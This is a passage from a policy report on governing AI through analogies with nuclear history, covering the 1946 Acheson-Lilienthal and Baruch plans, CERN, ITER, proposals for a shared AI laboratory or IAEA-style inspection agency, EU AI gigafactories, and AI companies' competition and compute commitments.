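| February 1960 | 140–200 ready to launch in mid-1961, 350–450 in mid-1963 | 185 in mid-1961, 640 in mid-1963 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 at the time, 75–125 in mid-1963 | About 50 in mid-1961, 250 in mid-1963 |

The Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. A later American estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), concluded that the Soviets had built only four launchers for their first type of ICBM outside the test range. That missile was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders decided to wait for a better one. By October 1963 they had 105 to 120 launchers in service,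 close to the revised forecast.

Part of the error arose because, until 1960, the agencies estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and politicians compared that figure with the number the United States planned to build. A high estimate also helped the Air Force, which wanted more missiles, and John F. Kennedy, who used the supposed gap in his campaign for president. It suited the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev too, who exaggerated his own forces and told his son that the real number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

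The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The agency was judging its own work, but the dates give its claim some support. The 1960 estimate had already cut the earlier forecast substantially, yet Kennedy kept warning of a Soviet lead until the election that November.

Better information eventually corrected the figures, but the arms race continued because the United States had already ordered its missiles and the Soviet Union, which really was behind, had good reason to catch up.

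### An authority that would own the dangerous stages

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out an American policy on international control. Acheson asked a board of consultants for help. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government electricity company, led the board. Oppenheimer was the board's only nuclear physicist, and the other members came from business and industry. The board worked for seven weeks, visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and in March produced the State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

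The board first considered letting each country run its own nuclear industry under a promise not to make bombs, with inspectors to check, but decided this would not work. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, so an inspector who found one would have to judge its owner's intentions. The inspectors would need to know as much as the engineers they were watching, and people that able would not want a job that was only policing. Countries would also keep competing to build plants that brought them closer to a bomb.

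The board therefore divided nuclear work by how dangerous it was. A new Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, and own and run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium. It would also research atomic explosives, so that no country could surprise it with a discovery. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and research, and run small reactors under licence.

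This would have made cheating much easier to recognise. Because only the authority could run a dangerous plant, anyone else who started to build one would be breaking the law, whatever reason they gave. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes such a move as "a plain and simple danger signal". Inspectors would only have to check whether a plant existed, much as foreign attachés in the 1920s had to see whether a shipyard was building a battleship.

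A country could still seize the authority's plants on its own soil. The board proposed to spread the plants and stockpiles around the world so that a seizure would bring little advantage. Suppose five powers each had a fifth of the capacity. If one of them seized its share, the others would know at once that it was preparing for war, and each could take over a plant of the same size. The plan would prevent a surprise attack with a bomb, though it could not make a bomb impossible to build. Gan's model of an AI pause depends on a similar comparison between the time a cheater needs and the time others need to notice and respond.

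The board knew the plan had two weak points. It hoped to let countries run larger power reactors on "denatured" fuel, mixed so that it was hard to use in a weapon. Scientists soon had to explain that the public had overestimated how much safety this would give, and plutonium later proved much harder to spoil than they had hoped. The transition to international ownership was a more serious problem, because the United States would have to share its knowledge step by step, and the board admitted that any of it could speed up a rival's work on a bomb. If the plan broke down halfway, the Americans would have given away part of their lead for nothing.

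### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch thought it lacked a way to punish cheats. The version he announced on 14 June 1946 added swift penalties for violations and barred the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, from using their usual veto to protect themselves from punishment. Baruch also weakened the authority's claim to own mines. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the new system was working.

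Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer five days later. He proposed a treaty that would ban making or using atomic weapons and require every country to destroy its stock within three months. At the time, only the United States had any to destroy. Each government would punish violations under its own laws. His plan did not include international ownership, and he insisted on keeping the veto.

At the end of December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report based on Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and talks continued until the Soviet Union vetoed the commission's proposals in the Security Council in June 1948. It tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949.

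### Why the plan failed

Many people at the time blamed Baruch's penalties for the plan's failure. The United States could count on most votes in the United Nations in 1946, so if the Soviet Union had no veto, a majority of American allies might have voted to punish it. But Gromyko's proposal also left out international ownership, the central idea of the original report, so dropping the penalties would not have resolved the larger objection.

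Another explanation is that the offer was unfair. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have drawn from nuclear history, cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues which finds that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The order of the steps supports this explanation. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its programme first, while the Americans kept their bombs until the end. Even after disposing of the bombs, the Americans would still have known how to build more. In July 1946, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

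Perhaps Stalin would have rejected any offer. He ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Spies at Los Alamos had passed him the design of the plutonium bomb, so he could expect to catch up. International ownership would also have brought foreign managers and inspectors into a country that kept even ordinary economic figures secret.

The last explanation has the best evidence, because Stalin made his decision before the Americans offered any terms. It also fits the naval cases. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 because it expected to lose a building race, while Germany refused a naval holiday in 1912 because it still hoped to catch up with Britain. The Soviet Union, like Germany, was behind and hoped to catch up. But the Americans never tested how far Stalin would go for a better offer, such as a halt to their own bomb production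 during the talks. They had little reason to try, because they believed a Soviet bomb was years away.

Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a proposal locking in one country's lead in AI cannot look fair to its rivals. The history also suggests that a country that expects to catch up soon may reject even a fair freeze, unless it fears the technology more than it wants to match the leader.

### Manhattan Projects for AI

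In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. It wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give the AI industry its highest priority for supplies, much as Groves had won first claim on scarce materials. "The Manhattan Trap", by Katzke and Futerman, argues against such a race.

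The commission assumed in its proposal that China was racing too. If Rendall and colleagues are right to doubt that, the United States could repeat its experience with Germany and race against a country that isn't racing. China, unlike wartime Germany, could see the American programme and respond to it.

In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that officials also compare to the Manhattan Project. The department's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a page it has since updated, describes a single system that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers with their scientific data and AI. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) gives the programme's aim as doubling scientific productivity within a decade. This purpose differs from the commission's because the programme does not set out to build AGI.

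A year later the programme had grown, but it was short of money. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counted 297 projects in the programme's first year. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion. The companies, which include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are mostly giving computing time and access to their models.

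Both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee proposed at most $468 million for work related to Genesis. Darío Gil, who runs the programme, said that "we are limited by funding". He has also denied reports that he was diverting money from other research. Groves avoided such arguments because Congress knew very little about the project it was funding.

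The AI race most resembles the bomb effort of the 1940s in urgency and scale. Officials again fear that a rival will build the technology first, and most of the cost is again in industrial plant. About 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went on making explosive material, and AI developers likewise spend heavily on chips, power and buildings. But this time companies, rather than the government, are the main builders. The $7.5 billion promised to Genesis is a quarter of the Manhattan Project's cost in 2012 prices, and the companies that lend it their models developed them for paying customers. A president who wanted to run frontier AI as Groves ran the Manhattan Project would have to take over or direct firms that compete with one another and serve users worldwide.

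The bomb project also had a clear test of success. On 16 July 1945 a plutonium device exploded in the New Mexico desert, and everyone present knew that the project had succeeded. AI has no equivalent test. Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI, and scientific productivity is hard to measure, so the people running an AI programme could keep asking for more money and more speed without ever reaching an agreed finish. The lack of a clear test would also make an agreement harder to reach, because the parties would need to settle which systems were dangerous before they could ban anyone from building them.

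The Acheson-Lilienthal plan is harder to copy for AI because AI already has commercial value. An AI version might give one international body the sole right to train the most capable models. Any other very large training run would then be a warning sign, whatever its stated purpose, and inspectors would need to know much less about what a company was doing inside its data centre. But in 1946 no country had a nuclear power station, so governments that accepted the plan would have given up an industry that did not yet exist. AI companies already have customers, investors and large numbers of chips to lose.

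## CERN, ITER and the proposals for a shared AI laboratory

The 1946 plan for international ownership of nuclear plants was never adopted, but eight years later twelve European countries set up a joint nuclear laboratory, CERN. People who want countries to build AI together usually take CERN as their model. They less often cite ITER, a fusion reactor that China, Russia, the United States, the European Union and others are building in the south of France. ITER is years late, but it is the better example of rivals sharing a machine.

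### How CERN works

After the Second World War many of Europe's best physicists worked in the United States, where the government was paying for ever larger particle accelerators. No single European country could afford to compete. At a UNESCO conference in Florence in 1950, the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed that UNESCO help Europeans set up a joint laboratory, which became CERN. Twelve states signed the founding convention in 1953: Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany and Yugoslavia. The convention came into force in September 1954. By 2025 CERN had 25 members.

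Each CERN member pays according to its national income, and the convention originally capped any one country's share at 25%. Germany now pays about a fifth of the budget. Chatham House explains that each member sends two delegates to the governing council, one for its government and one for its scientists, and that each country has a single vote regardless of how much it pays. Most decisions need only a simple majority. In practice the delegates look for wider agreement, since a country that keeps losing votes can leave. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, both over the cost, though Spain later came back.

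CERN's convention says that the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them available in some other way. CERN gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which one of its scientists had invented.

### Why CERN was easy to share

Nobody expected particle physics to produce a weapon or a commercial product. Some early planners wanted CERN to have a nuclear reactor too, but dropped the idea because reactors had military and industrial uses.

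In 1957 six European countries founded Euratom to develop nuclear power jointly. France, West Germany and Italy each had a reactor industry to protect, and they quarrelled over whose designs the joint programme should support. After 1967 the members could agree on research plans for only one year at a time. Five of the six had already joined CERN before Euratom was founded, and they were sharing its physics laboratory successfully in those years, so the trouble came mainly from trying to share nuclear power, where their national industries competed.

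CERN also benefited because none of its members had a lead to give up, and the United States, which did have one, was friendly. In August 1952 the team designing CERN's first large accelerator visited Brookhaven, a rival laboratory near New York. The Americans had just worked out a better way to focus a beam of particles with magnets, and they explained it to their visitors. CERN's team dropped its plans and designed a machine more than twice as powerful, which started up in November 1959, several months before Brookhaven's. The Americans lost very little except some prestige, whereas an AI company that gave a competitor the same kind of help could lose its customers.

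### Seven partners and one reactor

ITER is meant to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, could be a practical source of energy. Its designers aim for 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed joint work on fusion at their first summit in 1985. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the current agreement in 2006. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost, and each of the others pays about 9%.

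CERN's members mostly pay in cash, which the laboratory's own engineers spend. ITER's members provide about 90% of what they owe as parts. Each government wanted its companies to learn how to make the hardest components, because any of them might one day want to sell fusion reactors. So the members divided the work on single components among several countries. Europe and South Korea make the nine sections of the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel. Europe and Japan made the largest set of magnets, using superconducting wire from six of the seven members.

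This arrangement makes delays likely. If each of seven members has a 90% chance of delivering on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all seven do so is 48%. The reactor's central staff also cannot give orders to the manufacturers, who work for the members' own agencies. The agreement credits each part at a value fixed in advance, so a member generally bears any extra cost itself. When the central engineers wanted to change a design, they had to negotiate over who would pay. In 2015 the members gave a new director-general more authority and a reserve fund for such changes, but problems continued. The edges of some chamber sections did not match closely enough to weld, so workers had to repair them first.

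In 2006, ITER's members expected to build the reactor for about €5 billion and start it in 2016. The cost has since passed €20 billion, and under the 2024 schedule, research will begin in 2034 and the first runs with full fusion fuel in 2039. Much of the technology was new, the pandemic closed factories, and the French nuclear regulator halted part of the assembly, so the members' in-kind contributions don't explain all of the delay and extra cost. Universities in dozens of countries also built the detectors for CERN's largest accelerator as in-kind contributions, and the detectors worked.

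ITER shows that hostile governments can share a technology while its rewards are decades away. Russia kept delivering parts after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. But membership does not stop countries or their companies from pursuing fusion on their own. China is building its own reactor at Hefei, and private American companies have raised billions of dollars to develop fusion power first.

An AI laboratory could probably avoid some of ITER's delays. Chatham House points out that AI chips and servers come in standard units, so a computing centre can grow much faster than a scientific machine designed from scratch. Political agreement might take longer. ITER's members argued for about eighteen months over whether to build in France or Japan, and several new generations of AI models can appear in that time.

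### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The phrase covers at least four different aims.

| Aim | Members | Would it build frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| Catch up with the leaders | The EU and close partners | Yes, eventually |
| Make AI safer | As many countries as possible | Not necessarily |
| Replace rivalry with one leading project | A growing group of countries and companies | Yes |
| Pool the resources of countries outside the two superpowers | Countries other than the United States and China | Yes |

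The most detailed plan for catching up comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. Their central estimate of €31.5 billion includes €13 billion for 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, and €5 billion for the equipment that connects them. Buildings, cooling and power equipment cost another €6.5 billion, and a staff of 3,000, at an average of €500,000 a year each, costs €4.5 billion. They thought this would make Europe competitive with the leading companies by 2026, but the laboratory had not been built by then.

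The proposed laboratory would have no more than five computing sites, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data at high speed. Member states would be tempted to ask for one each. If the research failed, the laboratory could still rent its chips to companies and universities.

The sequel, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, proposes that a board of member countries keep ultimate control of the laboratory. One panel of independent experts would check that the work kept to its mission, and a second would advise on building and releasing larger models. The first members would be EU and other European Economic Area states, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory's legal form would be a "joint undertaking", a type of partnership that the EU treaties already allow. Some researchers would work in-house, while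 programme directors would pay for outside teams, as at ARPA, the American defence agency that funded the forerunner of the internet.

The plan gives the laboratory two jobs that may conflict. Juijn and colleagues say that its overriding goal should be to invent trustworthy AI by pursuing several lines of research that companies neglect, and that Europe shouldn't try to beat the Americans at their own methods. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, say the laboratory may be "the EU's last chance to catch up". If the laboratory were falling behind, its director would have to decide which job mattered more.

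A laboratory with the second aim, safety research, need not compete with anyone. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for a "CERN for AGI" in which countries would work together to make AGI safe. According to Chatham House, a safety laboratory could provide, among other things, tests of how reliable a model is, tools for auditing companies, and data for finding harmful biases. These are public goods, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research also makes cooperation easier.

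But a safety laboratory would probably not have the most capable models, so it would need companies to let it study theirs. They might refuse, or agree only after a long delay. Chatham House also reports a worry that moving safety researchers to a separate institution would take them away from the places where the risks first appear.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, proposes a civilian project that would start with a few companies and countries and grow until it led the world. The members would first build chips and data centres that even a major intelligence service could not break into. Next they would work together on safety, testing one another's models and agreeing on limits for further progress. Only then would they combine their computing power and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they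 would share the benefits with the rest of the world, often through weaker versions of the model. Brundage puts security and safety first because pooling everyone's best ideas straight away would create a system that was more dangerous and easier to steal.

A January 2026 blueprint addresses the fourth aim by proposing that countries outside the United States and China pool their resources. Such a group could bargain with more than its own models, since the Netherlands has ASML and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. It could insist on access to American AI in return for supplies, though such a trade agreement would not require a laboratory.

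### Europe's gigafactories

Europe is planning a set of large data centres called "gigafactories". The EU already supports 19 smaller ones, which it calls AI factories. EuroHPC JU, the joint European supercomputing body, describes these in *AI Factories* as hubs for developing trustworthy AI models. The gigafactories are meant to be about four times as powerful as the data centres now running in the EU, with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). On 30 July 2026, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven, offering €10 billion of public money and hoping to attract €20 billion from companies. The target for starting operations is mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

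Only about €2 billion of the €10 billion in public money is reasonably firm. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU has committed €1 billion so far, which participating countries must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on an EU budget that member states have not yet adopted, and participating countries would have to match that too. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (2026) adds that the chips will still be American.

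*EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) reported that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain were backing plans for the largest sites. Companies were more hesitant. *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (Economía Digital, 2026) reported that the Commission received 76 expressions of interest in 2025 but had no bids by late October 2026, and that it moved the deadline to 3 December. *KI-Gigafabriken* (Mittelstand Cafe, 2026) gave the original deadline as 12 November.

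*Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, the telecoms company Telia and three other firms announced a joint bid in November. Citing the newspaper *Handelsblatt*, Seyfferth (2026) reported on 4 December in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* that Vodafone and the web-hosting company Ionos had left a German consortium led by the builder Hochtief. The Commission has not yet picked any sites and expects to choose the winners early in 2027.

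Even if all seven open, they will be separate, subsidised data centres that private consortia own and run. The EU and its member states will promise to buy computing time rather than pay directly for construction, and the EU's promise can cover at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. The sites must find other customers for the rest. These may include the American cloud companies on which Europe wants to depend less, and Open Future notes that the services such customers run need not meet the project's rules on European control.

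Seven gigafactories at €4–5 billion each would cost €28–35 billion, about as much as the laboratory that Juijn and colleagues propose. They would hold at least 700,000 chips, compared with the laboratory's 400,000. But the gigafactories have no common research programme, and a model trained in one of them will belong to whoever trained it. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece in Science|Business, complains that the Commission's efforts fall far short of a real CERN for AI. The Centre for Future Generations is more hopeful about RAISE, a planned EU programme for AI in science. It told the Commission that RAISE could become the research part of its proposed laboratory.

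### Whether pooling ends a race

CERN let Europe join the race in particle physics but did not end it. The Soviet Union and its allies founded their own joint laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow, in 1956. After CERN discovered three important particles in 1983, the *New York Times* ran an editorial headlined "Europe 3, U.S. Not Even Z-Zero". The United States then began building a much larger accelerator in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993, after spending about $2 billion, because the cost kept rising. In 1997, having given up the contest to build the largest accelerator, the United States agreed to contribute $531 million to CERN's next one.

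The effect of a shared AI laboratory depends on who joins. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, the leader takes fewer precautions when the runner-up is close. If four teams have capabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster, the leader is 0.3 ahead and the chance of disaster is 70%.

If the two weakest teams merge and their capabilities add up, they move into second place with a capability of 0.6. The lead shrinks to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If they merge badly and reach only 0.45, the chance stays at 70%, because they are still in third place. If the two strongest teams merge instead, the chance falls to 50%, even if the merged team is no more capable than the leader was, because its nearest rival has only 0.3. If the merged team also shares enough of its winnings that the others mind losing only half as much, it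 can take every precaution.

A laboratory run by European countries, or by others outside the superpowers, would most resemble the merger of the weaker teams. It might be too far behind to affect the race, or it might succeed and add a serious competitor. Its members could have good reasons to build it either way, since they may want AI that no foreign government can cut off or a say in how the technology develops. But these are reasons to join a race, and governments that fund such a laboratory should not expect it to slow the other competitors.

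Reddel and Pataki reply that a public laboratory would avoid the dangerous competition between companies because it would serve society instead of shareholders. That may be true of the laboratory's own behaviour, but in the model the leader reacts to how close its rival is, and would relax only if it were sure the rival would never cut corners to overtake it. The founders could make it easier to believe that the laboratory would not cut corners by publishing their safety tests and binding themselves to stop if a model failed one, but they could not then also promise taxpayers to catch up by a certain date.

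Brundage's project resembles the merger of the strongest teams, and he relies on the same reasoning. With a large lead, the project could take its time over safety, and a small rival that ignored every precaution would still lose. The benefit depends on the leaders joining. A project that united the American companies without China would end the race among those companies but might intensify the race with China. China could see it as a bid for domination, much as Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to see an American Manhattan Project.

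### What the leaders would have to agree on

Brundage gives both companies and countries reasons to join. Governments that grow alarmed about AI might otherwise regulate companies heavily or take them over, and chipmakers could sell to customers that export rules now prevent them from supplying. Countries would be less exposed to one another's military AI and would have access to the best civilian systems. These reasons appeal most to companies and countries that do not expect to win the race. Those that expect to win would be giving up their lead, and they would want good answers to at least three questions.

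Under CERN's rules, a country that paid a fifth of the costs could lose a vote to two small ones. That is tolerable when the vote is about a new detector, but it would be much harder to accept if a majority could decide to release a powerful AI or to keep it from a member that felt threatened. Weighting votes by money or computing power would give the United States most of the control and leave other countries with little reason to join.

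Brundage proposes building the AI in one project while spreading the power to decide what happens to it. More serious decisions would need approval from more parties. Some decisions could go to people chosen by lot, who would have no country's or company's interest to defend. He also notes that a member with a secret project could use its vote to delay the others while it caught up.

Voting rules would not stop a host country from sending soldiers into the data centre. Spreading the sites around the world, as the 1946 plan proposed for nuclear plants, would work less well for AI, because a country that seized one of five data centres might get a complete copy of the model, whereas seizing a nuclear plant would have given it only that plant's share of the capacity. The country would still need enough chips to run the model on a large scale, so spreading the chips would help a little.

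**Security.** CERN publishes its results, so it has little need to guard them against theft. A frontier AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. RAND has defined five levels of security, from level 1, which can stop an amateur with about $1,000, to level 5, which might stop an intelligence service spending $1 billion on a single operation. Juijn and colleagues would keep most research at levels 1 and 2 so that outsiders could use it, and protect sensitive work at level 3 or 4. Brundage wants level 5 in place before anyone pools their most advanced work. He expects this to require government help, because only small AI data centres are secure.

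An international staff makes it harder to keep the research secret. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, came to Los Alamos as a member of the British team. One precaution is to give each group of researchers only part of the method, so that a single spy or defector can't take all of it. Brundage suggests trying this, but worries that too much secrecy inside the project would make outsiders less willing to trust it. Members would have joined partly to see what the others were doing.

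**Division of the gains.** CERN hardly had to divide any gains, because it had nothing to sell. ITER's members may all use what the project learns, whatever share they paid, and each hopes to make money from it at home. Reddel and Pataki propose shares that pay dividends when the AI laboratory sells its models, and they would give the participating companies and countries access to research and data. This might suit a European project that starts with nothing. But a company worth more than a trillion dollars would first want to know how many shares it would get for its existing models, and the other members would have good reason to value those models low. Brundage leaves the commercial terms open and says he is unsure how to handle military uses, which CERN's founders could simply exclude.

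### A laboratory or an inspection agency

In August 2026 critics of these plans argued that governments should instead set up an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations to weapons, but it does not own the power stations. Countries declare how much material they have, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. If the figures don't match, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council. An AI agency would similarly check that nobody had crossed "red lines", such as building a system with abilities that governments had agreed to forbid.

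The critics think AI safety suffers more from a lack of enforcement than from a lack of research. They think governments would fund a laboratory that tries to catch up, which would do little for safety. A laboratory that combined the leading companies and paused the race would help most, but they think the companies would never accept it. Creating an agency is easier than merging rivals. They propose that governments agree on red lines first and build the agency afterwards. Governments took a similar approach to protecting the ozone layer, with a general convention in 1985 and binding limits two years later. The proposal also has support from the industry. Altman and Hassabis have both called for something like the IAEA, and Amodei has called for enforceable limits.

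Nuclear history supports this order less well than the critics suppose. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and one of its main jobs was to promote nuclear power. Its inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq before 1991, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Above all, the treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and the agency mainly inspects the others. An AI agency would have to inspect the leaders in AI from the start, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union never let the IAEA inspect their weapons programmes.

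The best argument for a joint laboratory over inspection is that inspection leaves the motive for racing in place. Every company and country would still want to win, and the agency would have to keep catching every attempt to cheat. Joint owners of a single project would all gain from its success. A laboratory could also help inspectors by working out how to tell that a model has crossed a red line and how to check this without exposing the model to theft, which Brundage calls a key challenge. The 1946 plan warned that able people would turn down pure policing work, but they might take a job at a laboratory with the best equipment in the world.

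A shared laboratory would need inspectors, because its members could still run hidden projects at home. Brundage accepts that his plan would have to deal with this. Inspectors could start without a laboratory, by checking companies' existing data centres, and they would cost far less. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, about a twenty-fifth of what the Centre for Future Generations would spend on a laboratory. Hassabis has asked for both a laboratory to do research and an agency to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. If governments can manage only one at first, the agency is the better place to start, provided that the countries with the most advanced AI let the inspectors in.

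## How companies compete to build data centres and models

While governments discussed a joint laboratory, people who distrusted the leading AI company kept founding rivals. OpenAI began partly in response to Google, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Each new company then had to raise enough money to keep up with the others.

### Laboratories founded out of distrust

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, Demis Hassabis's London laboratory, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. He, Musk and several others launched OpenAI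 in December 2015. The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company, and *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* collects them.

At the trial in April 2026, Musk traced OpenAI's founding to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital minds (Fortune, 2026). Musk was suing OpenAI and speaking more than ten years after the event, so the emails are better evidence. They also show that Google was the main worry.

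By 2017 the founders also distrusted one another. As they discussed a for-profit company that Musk might control, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded him that OpenAI's purpose was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They wrote that Musk feared Hassabis could create one, so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023.

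Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with six colleagues. In an account quoted by Contrary Research, he describes a group inside OpenAI who believed that models would keep improving with more compute, and that compute alone would not give a model good values. Contrary Research also cites a press report that the split followed Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019, which made some staff fear that industry would capture OpenAI. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the Microsoft deal was not why they left. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

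Each group of founders believed that a more careful competitor would make AI safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra team usually makes AI less safe, unless it is strong enough to open up a clear lead. One commenter on the email archive argues that Musk's support for OpenAI "dramatically" intensified a race in which DeepMind had no real competition. That probably goes too far, since Musk was already comparing OpenAI's budget with Google's and Facebook's spending.

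Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless", according to emails that Fortune (2024) reported. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. This was too little because, according to one email in the archive, most progress came from running big experiments quickly. Researchers had learned to join many machines together for a single experiment, so a small laboratory with a few good computers could no longer keep up. Musk later wrote that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and it came to depend on Microsoft, although it had been founded to avoid dependence on Google.

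### The spending loop

Anthropic has done the same on a much larger scale. It published its finances in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and added its third-quarter results on 2 November.

The loop starts with a model that customers want. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Growth like that attracts investors. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of new Anthropic shares and Amazon bought about $5 billion.

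Most of the money buys compute. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were roughly double its revenue. Zinner reports that they fell to 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, because the company had ordered capacity in advance and its sales then grew faster than these costs. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) shows that developing future models cost several times as much as serving existing customers.

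Suppliers want long contracts before they put up a data centre, and they charge less for them. Zinner describes the largest ones:

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Whether it can leave early |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion by July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
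| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it does not use the computers. It is also leasing equipment for its own data centres, under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. Its commitments total $895.4 billion, of which $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) counts $213.8 billion of the total as commitments that a party can cancel or that depend on someone else's financing, buildings or permits. The total also excludes an estimated $150–175 billion of compute payments, according to EconoTimes'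 *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Anthropic has to keep growing to pay these bills. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, it would take in $68 billion over the next year, slightly less than the $70 billion due, and it would still have to pay its staff. Revenue would be about $87 billion if it grew by 10% every quarter, and about $195 billion if it kept growing at the third quarter's 47%. Anthropic could cover a bad year from the $146.6 billion it had in cash, investments and credit, but the full $895 billion is about 13 years of revenue at the current rate. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Its customers have made few such commitments, and Kahn notes that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

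To win those customers, Anthropic needs its next model to be better or cheaper than its rivals', so the loop starts again. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, closely read the parts of the prospectus he thought relevant. He concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the core of the company's business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

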